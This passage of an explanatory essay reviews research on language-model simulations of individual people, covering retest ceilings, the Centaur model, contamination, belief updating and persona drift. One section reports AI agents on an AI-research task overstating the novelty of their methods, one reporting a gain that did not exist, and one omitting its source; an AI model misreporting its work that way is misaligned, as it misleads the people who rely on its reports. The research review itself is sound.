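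Suppose a survey asks Ines to rate, from 0 to 100, how much she agrees that relatives should lend each other money, and she answers 20. The table divides her invented answer into these parts and gives each part's real share of the variance of deviations in Twin-2K-500. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, which measures how widely answers differ.

| Part of the answer | Ines (invented) | Share of variance in deviations |
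|---|---|---|
| Item mean | 60 | already subtracted |
| Her general tendency on all questions | −5 | 6.4% |
| Her settled view of this question | −30 | 54.8% |
| Noise on this occasion | −5 | 38.8% |

The two stable parts add up to 61.2%. Ahn and colleagues can estimate this figure from the retest because, if the noise on the two occasions is unrelated, the only thing that a person's two deviations share is the stable part, *s*:

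correlation between the two deviations = Var(*s*) ÷ [Var(*s*) + Var(noise)] = 0.612

No predictor can explain the noise, so the most any predictor could explain on this measure is 61.2% of the variance in deviations, the retest ceiling. The person model, which ran on GPT-4.1-mini, explained 5.28%, or about 9% of what was possible. It recovered about a tenth of the question-specific part, while the person's own earlier answer recovered 58%. The match is therefore weak mostly because the model misses settled views that people hold.

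This calculation counts a change of mind as noise. If Ines had heard about Tomas's eviction between the two surveys and come to favour lending for good reasons, her new answer would be part of the 38.8%. A model that captured all the stable signal would repeat the past perfectly, so these scores can show that a model repeats the past poorly but not whether it can originate something new.

Ahn and colleagues also scored a baseline that predicts the mean answer to each question for every participant. It beat the language model in all four data sets they examined, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. In Twin-2K-500, the baseline reached 92.6% of the retest score, compared with 89.0% for the person models in the early result, calculated the same way.

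This baseline has an advantage because it uses other people's answers to the question it predicts, and the language model never sees those answers. It is therefore more useful for interpreting a score than as a fair competitor. Few researchers have used it. Ahn and colleagues reviewed 52 empirical papers that apply simulated answers and found six that compared them with each participant's answers over several questions. None of the six used the item mean as a baseline.

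Later claims need the same comparison. *Mind the Gaps* (Dahiya, 2026), from the company Semilattice, reports on 400 models that the company trained on the public writing of clusters of similar people. Their accuracy was 0.775 on the measure that Peng and colleagues used. The two studies used different questions and subjects, so their scores are not directly comparable. But the item mean alone reaches 0.769 on 133 questions from the mega-study, so a score of 0.775 could involve very little knowledge of individuals.

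### What the record adds, and what training takes away

The small match that remains is specific to individuals. When Ahn and colleagues randomly reassigned the mega-study's predictions to other participants 10,000 times, the share of variance explained fell from 4.44% to at most 0.036%. If the predictions had reflected only how people answer in general, reassigning them would not have lowered that share.

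The share rose from 0.10% when the model received no personal information to 2.19% with demographic facts and 4.44% with the full record. Other language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better than GPT-4.1. Ridge regression, a simple statistical method, reached 9.00% from the same records, so the records contained more information about the individuals than the language models extracted. However, the regression was also trained on other participants' answers to the target questions, which the language models lacked.

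How much a model recovered also depended on the topic. In Twin-2K-500, the model's predictions accounted for 13.4 percentage points of the variance on ten questions about policy support, but only 0.4 points on 29 other questions. People's settled views accounted for about half of the variance in both sets of questions. Ahn and colleagues can't tell whether the records lacked relevant information about the other topics or the model failed to use it.

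Fine-tuning on human answers made the simulated population look more realistic but made the models of individual people worse. In the mega-study, the typical spread of the models' answers rose from 63% to 93% of the human spread, but the question-specific signal they recovered fell from 4.31 to 1.71 percentage points. In Twin-2K-500, the signal recovered by a different model fell from 5.67 to 0.52 points after fine-tuning. The mega-study models gave more varied answers but often attached them to the wrong people, so measuring only variety would have wrongly suggested that fine-tuning had made them more individual.

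Fine-tuning on the right data can help. Park and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' interviews, surveys and answers to the target questions. Its agreement with people outside the training data rose from 69.0% to 75.2%. In the economic games, however, their fine-tuned models predicted the same answer for nearly everyone.

### Evidence that models can capture individuals

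The revised study by Park and colleagues is the strongest evidence against treating every person model as a copy of the average respondent. With interviews and surveys, their simulations beat the most common answer by 13.5 percentage points, whereas the models that Ahn and colleagues examined did worse than the item mean. The spread of the simulations' answers was 87% of the human spread, up from 70% with demographic facts.

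Park and colleagues also repeated some of the mega-study's checks on 200 participants. Simulations based on demographics agreed with a generic simulation, given no information about the person, 75% of the time and with the person 61% of the time. Simulations that also used interviews and surveys agreed with the generic simulation 64% of the time and with the person 73% of the time. They agreed with the person slightly more often than they agreed with a demographic stereotype.

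The two research groups used different language models, records and questions, so it is hard to say which difference matters most. The questions probably matter. Park and colleagues asked about politics, religion and family, and the prompt for their best simulations included the same person's answers to other questions from the same survey. Many of the mega-study's tasks had no obvious connection to anything in the record. The large gap that Ahn and colleagues found between policy questions and the rest also suggests that the choice of questions affects the results.

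Simulations may still fall short on subjects that should suit them. Wang and colleagues added a study of what Americans believe about the opposing party because knowing someone's own party should help there. Newer models and richer records improved some results but did not reliably reduce the number of people researchers would need to survey. Wang and colleagues found that simulations can reproduce the average effect of an experiment while revealing little about which individuals differ from that average.

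### When a departure is a return to the average

Many person models therefore reproduce the average respondent, or the base model's approximation of one, more than they reproduce the person. The less a model captures of an unusual person, the more often its answers will differ from that person's archive, and an observer who knows only the archive may mistake those differences for new ideas.

The risk is greatest with people who are far from average. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave language models the Facebook posts of 125 people and had the models fill in a personality questionnaire as each person. GPT-4's average error for openness to experience was 0.50 on a scale from 1 to 5, but its error was about 1.1 for the quarter of people with the lowest scores and 0.2 for the quarter with the highest. Two smaller models that saw no posts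 had slightly lower average errors of 0.47.

When Di Cursi and colleagues gave GPT-4 the person's actual personality scores instead of the posts, it turned them into consistent answers fairly well. Its main difficulty therefore seems to have been inferring personality from ordinary writing. The models they tested are old, and newer ones may do better. Still, an archive like Ines's emails is more like those posts than like a two-hour interview designed to cover a whole life.

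Suppose Ines's emails suggest a willingness to lend of about 20 out of 100, the average person's is 60, and the model of Ines answers 55 to a question about an unfamiliar kind of loan. The simulated Ines could have become more generous, or the model could have stopped following her persona and answered almost as it would for anyone. Control versions of the model, without a persona or with strangers' personas, would help show which happened. Moving toward the average doesn't rule out a real revision, since people who reconsider an unusual opinion may well end up with a common one.

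The tester can separate the two by using questions on which Ines differs from the average in opposite directions. For example, she might be less willing than most people to lend money but more willing to spend her weekends driving relatives around. A fall back to the average would make the simulated Ines more willing to lend and less willing to drive. If the simulated Ines has instead come to care more about relatives in danger, she should become more willing to do both for a relative in danger, even though the extra driving takes her further from the average.

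## What do models of people do in situations they have not met?

A well-known experiment is a poor test of how a person model handles something new, because the base model was probably trained on accounts of it and can repeat the published result without using the archive. Peng and colleagues suspected this problem, known as contamination, when their models reproduced the result of a classic experiment on default options but not that of a new one.

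Testers have three main remedies. They can write tasks that nobody has published, but these may closely resemble published ones. They can change the rules of a known task so that the published answer no longer fits, but this proves little if people behave much the same under both sets of rules. They can also use events from after the training cutoff, the date of the latest text the model learned from, but each new base model has a later cutoff, so its training text may include those events.

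A person model has two cutoff dates, one for the base model's training text and one for the person's archive. Suppose Ines's emails stop in 2024, her bank closes its last local branch in 2025, and the training text runs to 2026. The closure is not in her archive, but the base model may have been trained on accounts of how thousands of other pensioners reacted to similar closures. An event tests how the whole system handles something new only if it happened after both dates.

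### A model trained on 160 experiments

The most ambitious attempt to predict people across many situations is Centaur, a model that Binz, Akata and colleagues (*Centaur*, 2024) made by fine-tuning Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B. They wrote out 160 psychology experiments as text, including the instructions and what each participant saw and chose. The experiments cover 60,092 people and about 10.7 million choices. *Nature* published a later version of the study in 2025.

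Centaur predicts a participant's next choice from the transcript of their session so far. The transcript therefore serves as a persona, although Centaur has no archive of anyone's life.

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest. They also tested it on experiments left out of the fine-tuning data. They scored the model by its average surprisal, calculated with natural logarithms. A score of 0.44, for example, means the model typically gave a probability of *e*^−0.44, or 0.64, to the choice the person made. The table converts their scores to probabilities in this way.

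| Typical probability given to the person's choice | Centaur | Llama without fine-tuning | Specialised psychological model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Familiar task, new story | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Three options instead of two | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| Logical reasoning | 0.19 | 0.15 | none |

Centaur did best in every row, but the rows differ in how new the situation was. In the first, only the people were new. The second kept the structure of a training task in which participants choose a spaceship to reach a planet with treasure, but changed the story to one about magic carpets. In the third, participants chose repeatedly among three options with unknown payoffs. The training data had no experiments with exactly three options, but some with two and some with more than three, so Centaur could have interpolated between them.

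The logic questions differed most from the fine-tuning data, from which Binz and colleagues had excluded all studies of logical reasoning. Fine-tuning still improved the predictions, but Centaur gave people's actual answers low probabilities. The questions were based on a law school admission test whose items normally have five possible answers. If the experiment kept all five, random guessing would give each answer a probability of 0.20, slightly better than Centaur's result.

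Leaving a study out of the fine-tuning data also doesn't remove it from the text that Meta used to train Llama. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) argue in *Not Even Wrong* that it is hard to judge how Centaur performs in unexpected situations, because no evidence of this is independent of its training. They add that the frozen model does not learn from a new task.

The result with the magic carpets may not have required training on human choices. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) tested language models that had no special training on this kind of task but were given a retrieved description of its structure. These models fitted people's choices about as well as Centaur did, and some of the differences were not statistically significant.

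### Predictions without the question

A model can predict someone's next choice without understanding the task if the person's earlier choices are informative enough. *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (Liu and Ding, 2025) tested for this shortcut by removing information from the transcripts of the four tasks on which Centaur had fitted human behaviour best.

In one of these tasks, participants learn which trees grow well in each of two gardens. They see how leafy and how branchy a tree is, then press I to plant it or J to reject it, and find out how many points they earned. Liu and Ding altered the transcripts in three ways:

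- They deleted the instructions but kept the record of trees, choices and points.
- They deleted everything except the participant's choices, leaving only a string of letters.
- They replaced the instructions with an order to choose J every time, whatever else the text said.

Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* paraphrases the last of these as "Please choose option A", and many readers will know the study in that form.

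If Centaur had followed the order, its predictions would have been far from what the participants did. Instead, it kept predicting their usual choices and still beat the specialised psychological models on all four tasks. It did the same with no instructions, and when given only the string of letters, it beat them on two of the four. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues, such as whether a participant tends to repeat a choice or alternate.

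The string of letters is the strongest part of this evidence because it contains nothing about trees or points. The order to press J is harder to interpret. In the rest of the transcript, the participant keeps pressing both I and J, so she is clearly not following the order. A good forecaster would expect her to keep ignoring it. Centaur's failure to choose J every time may therefore reflect good prediction of her behaviour rather than poor reading of the order.

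Centaur also used the information that Liu and Ding removed. On every task, it fitted people's choices significantly better with the original transcripts than with any of the altered ones. Live Science points out in Centaur's defence that it also predicted people and scenarios that were not in its training data, which Liu and Ding did not address. Predicting new people is weak evidence, since a shortcut that works for most participants in an experiment will usually work for the remaining 10%. Predicting new scenarios is stronger evidence. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who worked on neither study, told Live Science that four tasks were too few to refute the approach, but that Liu and Ding had done enough to "shift the burden of proof".

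The same check would be easy to run on a model of a person. Suppose the model of Ines is given nine requests for money with her answers, and predicts her answer to a tenth. If it scores equally well when the tester deletes all ten requests and leaves only her nine answers ("no, no, no, yes, no" and so on), the score is no evidence that its predictions depend on who was asking or why.

### Predicting the next choice and acting alone

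Most of Centaur's scores come from predicting one choice at a time. After each prediction, the transcript shows what the person really did, so a mistake has no effect on the next prediction. When a simulated person acts alone, its later choices build on its own earlier ones, so a mistake can affect what follows. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, call these two abilities predictive and generative performance, and show that a model can have one without the other.

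Their example uses two slot machines. One pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and halfway through the session the odds swap without warning. A participant might play the better machine, notice the swap after five bad rounds, and switch for good on round 56 of 100. A forecaster that always predicts she will repeat her last choice would be right on 98 of the 99 rounds after the first. But if that forecaster played the game itself, it would never switch machines, so it can predict her choices almost perfectly without being able to adapt as she does.

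Namazova and colleagues tested Centaur both ways on three tasks. When Centaur acted alone, the software added the model's choices and their results to the transcript, as if the model were a participant.

The game with the swapped odds was similar to one in Centaur's training data. Centaur predicted the next choice better than Llama without fine-tuning did. Acting alone, however, it adapted only weakly to the swap. In some runs it never changed machines, and in others it moved between them as if at random. Llama predicted less well but changed over more convincingly. The players it had to predict in this task were not people but a simple learning program, which keeps an estimate *V* of each machine's value and updates it after each result *r*:

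*V* ← *V* + 0.5 × (*r* − *V*)

If the estimate is 0.5 and the machine pays out (*r* = 1), the estimate rises to 0.75. The comparison therefore shows a gap between predicting and acting, but it doesn't show how closely either model resembles humans on this task.

The next task, which was in Centaur's training data, did use human records. Participants choose between two machines after four practice rounds, knowing whether they have one free choice left or six. People with six choices left are more willing to try the machine that looks worse, because they can still use what they learn. Centaur predicted people's choices about as well as a specialised model. But when it acted alone, the number of choices left had no such effect, and its choices did not improve over the rounds as people's did.

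This conflicts with Binz and colleagues, who also let Centaur act alone on the same task and found that it explored about as much as people. But Binz and colleagues estimated how strongly each simulated player valued information, while Namazova and colleagues counted how often it chose the better machine. A model might match people on one measure and not the other, so the disagreement is unresolved.

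The last task, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, was not in the fine-tuning data. Players have to work out from feedback whether to match cards by colour, shape or number, and the rule changes without notice. A specialised model with four adjustable settings did better than Centaur at both predicting and acting. Centaur often stuck to a rule after feedback that it was wrong, and often abandoned a rule that was working. People make both errors much less often.

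Centaur's training may explain some of the gap. During training it always saw the participant's real earlier choices, so it was never trained to recover from its own mistakes. A person model fine-tuned on old emails is trained the same way. It may predict each of Ines's replies well when it sees the real earlier correspondence, yet drift into repetition or nonsense over a simulated year in which it continues from its own emails.

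A test can show that a simulated person has originated something new only if the model acts alone, because a new value has to shape later choices. If the tester keeps replacing the model's choices with the real Ines's choices from the transcript, any change of mind disappears at the next step. But when the model acts alone, the tester can no longer score it choice by choice, because once the simulated Ines lends money that the real Ines refused to lend, the two are in different situations. The tester has to compare broader patterns, such as how quickly each changes course after a loan goes wrong.

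### Agents built from a theory

Manning and Horton (2026), in *General Social Agents*, show that the right preparation can make language models much better at predicting what people do in new tasks, where the evidence so far might suggest they do badly. They give a language model a theory of how people reason, adjust it to fit one experiment, and check it on different experiments before using it to predict new ones.

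One study began with a published game in which two players each request a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 more. Someone who ignores the other player asks for 20. Someone who expects the other to ask for 20 asks for 19, someone who expects 19 asks for 18, and so on. Economists call these players level 0, 1 and 2. In the original experiment with 108 students, 62% chose 17 or 18. OpenAI's GPT-4o, without special instructions, chose 19 in 87% of runs.

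Manning and Horton wrote ten prompts that described different ways of playing, such as varying between levels 1, 2 and 3. They then calculated which mixture of the ten came closest to the students' choices. That mixture gave 47% of the weight to the prompt for levels 1 to 3 and 34% to one that ranged from level 0 to level 5. Most of the rest went to prompts for choosing low numbers at random or taking the safe 20.

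They measured the remaining error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

divergence = Σ *P*(choice) × ln[*P*(choice) ÷ *Q*(choice)]

*P* is the share of people who made each choice, and *Q* is the share of simulated players who did. The result is the average extra surprisal from predicting people with the simulation, and it is zero if *P* and *Q* match exactly. The researchers fitted the mixture only to the basic game, then tested it unchanged on two variants with different payoffs.

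| Divergence from human choices | GPT-4o without instructions | Fitted mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Basic game | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| Variant where asking for less costs little | 0.93 | 0.15 |
| Variant where 20 also beats 11 | 0.95 | 0.28 |

For comparison, they fitted a mixture of ten prompts that each said to pick a particular number every time. This mixture only reproduced the students' choices, so it matched the basic game perfectly, with a divergence of zero, and fit better than the theory. On both variants, it did worse than the theory and worse than GPT-4o without instructions.

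The researchers then wrote four new games, with choices from 1 to 10 or 1 to 7, and registered their plans and prompts in advance. All the simulated players chose before any of the 955 human participants did. The fitted mixture reduced the error by 53% to 73% compared with GPT-4o without instructions. In two of the games, it predicted the new participants' choices better than the original students' choices did.

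A larger test dealt with the worry that four games might be a lucky selection. Manning and Horton defined a family of 883,320 games by varying features such as the range of numbers and the rule for the bonus. In one of them, players choose a number from 5 to 14 and receive that number minus two, and both get 10 more points if their choices differ by exactly six. The researchers drew 1,500 games at random and had 4,500 people play one game each. On average, the mixture gave people's actual choices:

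- 1.54 times as much probability as GPT-4o without instructions, or about 0.6 bits less surprisal
- 1.48 times as much as the cognitive hierarchy model, an established theory of how many steps ahead people reason
- 1.38 times as much as a Nash equilibrium, where no player could gain by changing strategy alone

Because the games were a random sample, the result applies to the whole family, not just the games people played. The design also offers a way around contamination. Manning and Horton think that in practice nobody can obtain test data that is certain to be absent from a language model's training text. But nearly all of these games existed nowhere before they defined them, and if a few had appeared in the training text, the random sample would include them in proportion. The guarantee doesn't cover situations outside the family, such as bargaining over a house or lending to a nephew.

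For person models, the main limit is that the simulation estimates how many people will choose each number without modelling any particular participant. Each person also made only one choice, so the test does not show whether the simulated players would learn over repeated games as people do. Both researchers have a financial interest in Expected Parrot, whose software they used, and Horton advises Anthropic.

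The study tests new situations but not new strategies. The games were unfamiliar, but the prompts contained all the ways of reasoning before anyone played. A participant who invented a way of playing that none of the ten prompts described would only have worsened the mixture's score. Similarly, a model of Ines might correctly predict her answer about a half-share in a fishing boat by applying her rule about lending, without adding anything to the rule.

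### New results from the base model

Whether a language model can invent anything at all is a separate question, and it has been answered in mathematics. The 3-SAT problem is to decide whether some combination of true and false values for a set of variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving at most three of the variables. With 100 variables there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, about 10³⁰. Since 1999, many computer scientists had assumed that even the best possible method would need exponentially more work as the number of variables grows. This assumption is called the exponential time hypothesis.

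In October 2026, AI systems at two companies disproved a 27-year-old hypothesis in computer science, in proofs written so that a computer can check every step. An internal Claude model at Anthropic found the core of a faster algorithm on October 16 without human input, according to the company's account in Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026), a Turkish news report. OpenAI says its own model refuted the hypothesis the same day and that the computer check of its proof was completed the next day. Both algorithms are theoretical, and Anthropic does not promise faster software in its paper.

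Contamination cannot explain this result, because no training text contained the algorithm and hundreds of papers on the subject assumed it was impossible. Unsolved problems are therefore the best unpublished tasks for ruling out contamination, provided that someone can check the answers.

Inventing a new method for training AI models has proved harder. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI. Researchers had recently published a technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch AI asked two models whose training text predated that publication, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to find a technique that worked as well. Each had 3,000 hours of specialised processor time and no internet access.

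Sol achieved 35% of the human technique's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after the evaluators accounted for how much its method slowed training. Even that small gain seems to have come from methods it had already learned. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance, though the model reported an improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and both write-ups exaggerated how new their methods were.

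Before Epoch AI finished its report, newer models came out whose training text probably included the paper. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, got the highest score with a method based on a partial reconstruction of the published technique, though none of the newer models fully matched the human result. GPT-6 Astra left the source out of its write-up, but the record of its work showed that it had searched the code for the technique's name. Someone who read only the write-up could have mistaken a remembered technique for an invention, and the same could easily happen when a person model explains where its idea came from.

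Another approach is to give AI agents research questions with no published answers. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports on such tests and lists creativity and judgment among the agents' current limitations. Mathematics may suit these systems better because a computer can check each step of a proof, while assessing a training method takes costly experiments, and a useless method can look good by chance.

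Neither the success with 3-SAT nor the failures at AI research show what a simulated person can originate, because no simulated person took part. If a developer gave Ines's archive to the model that found the algorithm, "Ines" might produce the algorithm too. It would be new to the world and correct, but nobody would credit it to a retired bus driver's way of thinking. Similarly, if "Ines" designs a repayment plan for Tomas that no lender has ever offered, the idea could equally come from the base model. Base models will contribute such ideas more often as they get better at inventing things.

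Russell Impagliazzo, one of the two computer scientists who proposed the exponential time hypothesis, regretted that no human had disproved it. In an interview in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), he said that people who solve a problem also share the thinking behind the solution, which is often worth more than the solution itself. Mathematicians can accept a proof without knowing how its author found it, but to decide whether the repayment plan is Ines's, a tester needs to know which reasons produced it and whether they were hers.

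## Can a model of a person change its beliefs and values for reasons?

The model of Ines, the retired bus driver, has always refused to lend money. Tomas tells it that he lost his flat after borrowing from a high-interest lender, and it agrees to lend. It may have revised its view because of what he told it. But it may also have given in to him, slipped out of character, or produced an answer that would have appeared in one run out of ten even without his story.

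### Telling revision from compliance, drift and noise

A revision is a change of belief or value caused by a reason. It should exceed the random variation between answers, so that the new answer keeps coming back when the tester repeats the question. It should depend on the content of the reason, so that news of an eviction has more effect than mere insistence. It should also last, though this is demanding, since most changes in people's survey answers don't. It should affect the model's choices as well as its statements about itself.

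The table shows what a tester might expect if the simulated Ines's change of mind had only one explanation. "Drift" means the model gradually loses its persona as a conversation gets longer. The last row assumes a system that stores memories between conversations.

| What the tester does | Noise | Compliance | Drift | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the request from the same saved state | Mostly refuses | Lends | Lends | Lends |
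| Replaces the eviction story with insistence | Mostly refuses | Lends | Lends | Refuses |
| Replaces it with an equally long chat about gardening | Mostly refuses | Refuses | Lends | Refuses |
| Has a stranger in similar danger ask, without insisting, a month later | Mostly refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Lends |

Actual changes of belief are likely to mix compliance with revision. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) found that the two share some mechanisms. Language models revised their answers in response to outside sources as well as users, and did so more when a claim looked better supported. They also deferred to users when no approval was at stake, and the parts of the network behind this deference mattered for updating in general. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model goes along with a user's false belief because it gives the user's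 word more weight than the evidence behind it warrants.

If a change has several causes, the tester should measure how much each contributes. Suppose the model of Ines lends in 5 runs out of 100 when Tomas simply asks, in 30 when he insists, and in 80 when he insists and also describes the eviction. Insistence then accounts for 25 percentage points of the increase, and the story for another 50. Another version, in which Tomas insists and tells an irrelevant story, would show whether the story has to be relevant to have this effect.

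In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) gave eight language models, without personas, 78 moral dilemmas to answer on a seven-point scale. They then gave each model an argument for a different answer and measured how its probabilities shifted. When the argument favoured a position one or two points away, the models' average answer typically moved 30% to 50% of the way there. For positions at least four points away, it moved only 7% to 24% of the way. Differences in how persuasive the arguments were explained little of this pattern, so the models were responding partly to how far the position was from their original answer.

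Wang and Koch also invented earlier answers and attributed them to different sources. Answers presented as the models' own generally influenced them more. So if a person model's updating memory records that "Ines" agreed to lend, the model may keep lending because of that record rather than the original reason. The tester can check this by deleting the decision from memory, leaving the story of the eviction, and seeing whether the model reaches the same decision again.

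### Do models change their minds as people do?

Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) compared individual people's changes of mind with simulated ones in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*. They asked 391 people in the UK for their views on universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs such as Ozempic. For each topic, participants answered on a five-point scale, read three Reddit comments, answered again, and ranked the comments by how convincing they were. Six language models then simulated every participant, using a prompt with the person's demographic details, personality scores, familiarity with the topic and first answer, and the same comments.

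Five of the six models showed no significant bias in either direction, but they could still be inaccurate, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. GPT-5-Mini's average error was 0.01 points when opposite errors could cancel, and 0.82 points when the direction of each error was ignored. Gemini 3 Flash, the most accurate model, was still off by 0.64 points on average.

The simulated people changed their first answers more often than the real participants did, but by smaller amounts. Most of the models also gave too many neutral answers and too few strong ones.

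The rankings of the comments come closest to showing whether the models had identified people's reasons. Pohl and colleagues compared each person's ranking with the model's using Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

Three comments make three pairs, so if Ines and her model order two pairs the same way and one differently, τ is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. The six models' average τ ranged from −0.036 to 0.020, so their rankings were essentially unrelated to the participants' rankings. Participants disagreed about which comments were convincing, while each model tended to rank the same comments highly whoever it was simulating. Participants ranked each set only once, so part of the mismatch may be noise in their rankings.

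Some simulated changes also depended on wording. Half the participants saw each statement in a negative form, such as "There should be no Universal Basic Income". Gemini 3 Flash's simulated people lowered their support for a basic income by 0.54 points after seeing the positive form and by 0.05 after the negative one. The real participants lowered theirs by similar amounts, 0.43 and 0.36.

The models also had to be given the person's real starting view. When they had to infer it from the rest of the persona, all six got the spread of first answers wrong, and their final answers then differed systematically from people's. Leaving out the demographic details and personality scores made no consistent difference. Pohl and colleagues warn of "simulation drift" in longer simulations, where each round starts from views that the previous round produced. A person model that updates its own memory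 could drift in the same way. Even if its first revision were faithful to Ines, its tenth would start from nine simulated changes that she never made.

Other people's opinions can be influential even when their arguments are poor. Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, had 12 open models simulate 341 participants in an earlier experiment on social networks. Participants rated their belief in a statement about immigration or oil and fuel from 0 to 4, saw other people's ratings and reasons, and could then change their own rating. Proma and colleagues measured social influence as the correlation between two differences:

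- the average of the others' ratings minus the participant's first rating
- the participant's second rating minus their first

If Ines starts at 1, the others average 3 and she moves to 2, the differences are 2 and 1. The correlation was about 0.32 for people. It was higher for 11 of the 12 models, significantly so for eight, and reached 0.55 for one.

The models therefore moved toward other people's views more readily than the participants did, but this may not all be compliance. The reasons the others gave may have persuaded the models. The first rating also appears in both differences, so random error in it produces some correlation even if the others had no influence. The personas contained only demographic facts and personality scores, and a model with Ines's whole archive might change its ratings less readily.

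### Personality after life events

People often change because of what happens to them rather than because of an argument. In *Do AI Personas Grow?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how simulated people respond to 11 life events, including marriage, unemployment and retirement. They invented 100 personas that differed in gender, world region and personality. Each persona completed the Big Five Inventory, a 44-item questionnaire that scores extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness from 1 to 5. It then read about an event, wrote a reflection on it, and completed the questionnaire again.

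Research on people gave the expected direction of change for 27 combinations of event and trait. For example, people tend to become more conscientious after starting work and less so after retiring. The researchers' score, BFI-Adapt, is the average over those 27 combinations of

κ × (2*D* − 1) × *m*

κ measures agreement between the answers before and after the event, corrected for chance, with negative values set to zero. *D* is the share of changed answers that moved in the more common direction, so it ranges from 0.5 to 1. The last factor, *m*, is 1 if that direction matches the human one and 0 if it doesn't.

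Nine questions measure conscientiousness, so 100 personas give 900 answers. Suppose 200 of those answers change after the personas start work, 160 upward and 40 downward, and κ is 0.85. Then *D* is 160/200, or 0.8, and the combination scores 0.85 × 0.6 × 1, or 0.51. The same answers after retirement would score zero. Across 14 models, the highest average score was 0.348, from Gemini 3 Flash, and the lowest was 0.044.

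Because κ rises when more answers stay the same and *D* counts only those that change, a model that altered a single answer out of 900 in the right direction would score almost 1 on this formula. A high score therefore doesn't show that the change was realistic in size. Wang and colleagues checked size separately and found that only 11% to 16% of each model's responses fell within the range they took as typical of people.

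In other respects the changes were robust. When eight models took the questionnaire twice with no event in between, their trait scores moved by 0.025 to 0.080 points on average. After an event and a reflection, the scores moved by 0.100 to 0.237 points. When the researchers reworded the events, 80% to 93% of the average changes kept the same direction. After three unrelated turns of conversation, 63% to 85% of the clear changes were still in the same direction, though three turns is a very short test of whether a change lasts.

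The direction of the changes was much less convincing. Across the main group of 11 models, 14 of the 27 typical changes matched the human direction and 13 went the other way, about what chance would produce. The clearest failure was retirement, after which typically 64% of the personas became more conscientious and 7% less. If Ines's archive had ended on her last working day, her model might well have made the same mistake about her next few years. The models also changed traits about as often when human studies gave no definite direction as when they did.

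The personas reacted too similarly. The standard deviation of their changes was typically 0.19 points, while Wang and colleagues' benchmark for people was 0.5 to 0.8. But that benchmark seems to describe how much people differ in a trait, not how much their changes differ, so the true gap is uncertain.

The changes in personality scores hardly carried over into decisions. The researchers also gave the personas ten practical scenarios before and after each event. The correlation between changes in scores and changes in decisions ranged from 0.003 to 0.105, and it was distinguishable from zero for only three of the eight models tested.

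BFI-Adapt tests whether a simulated person's changes resemble those of people in general, not whether the simulated person revises anything for a reason. A model could score very well by giving everyone the average change, even though a particular retiree may become more conscientious while retirees on average become less so. Events can also change people without giving them reasons. Losing a job, for example, may make someone less conscientious without convincing them that carelessness is good.

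### When the character fades

A questionnaire can also miss a change that is visible in conversation. In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) gave seven models personas with different levels of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and had each talk to a neutral partner for 18 turns. The personas rated their own symptoms on a scale from 0 to 36, and three language models rated the symptoms shown in the conversation.

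| Persona | Own rating, turn 6 | Own rating, turn 18 | Observers' rating, turn 6 | Observers' rating, turn 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High ADHD | 28.2 | 28.4 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| Moderate ADHD | 16.8 | 16.8 | 13.2 | 10.8 |

The personas kept describing themselves the same way while showing less and less of the character. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues offer other possible explanations for this decline. The conversation may have turned to subjects where symptoms are less visible, the neutral partner may have given the persona little to react to, or the observers may have judged longer texts differently.

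Self-descriptions are not always so stable. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) reports that, over extended dialogues, models' Big Five scores moved from those of their personas toward the models' scores without a persona. One explanation, which *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews, is that the persona becomes a smaller part of the text as the conversation grows, so it influences each new word less.

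This kind of drift could easily be mistaken for a change of mind. If the base model without a persona is more generous than Ines, her model may become more willing to lend after a long conversation on any topic. Starting a new conversation with the persona at the top of the prompt should undo drift but preserve a revision, provided that the system stored what "Ines" learned.

Even a stable belief does not guarantee matching behaviour. *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (Mannekote, Davies and colleagues, 2025) used a game in which one player has $10 and can send some of it to another. The amount sent triples, and the second player decides how much to return. The researchers asked models how traits such as age affect what people send, then had the models play the game as people with those traits. The models' stated beliefs did not consistently match their characters' choices.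 When the researchers put a different belief into the prompt, the match tended to get worse, so telling a model what to believe did not reliably change how its characters acted.

The models in that study are old, but *The Personality Illusion* (2025) also found, using four tasks, that models' self-reported traits did not match their behaviour. People often fail to live up to their stated values too, so a person model's words and actions don't need to match perfectly. Still, if the simulated Ines says she now cares more about relatives in danger, the tester needs to see what she does when one of them asks for help.

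### Taking the reason away

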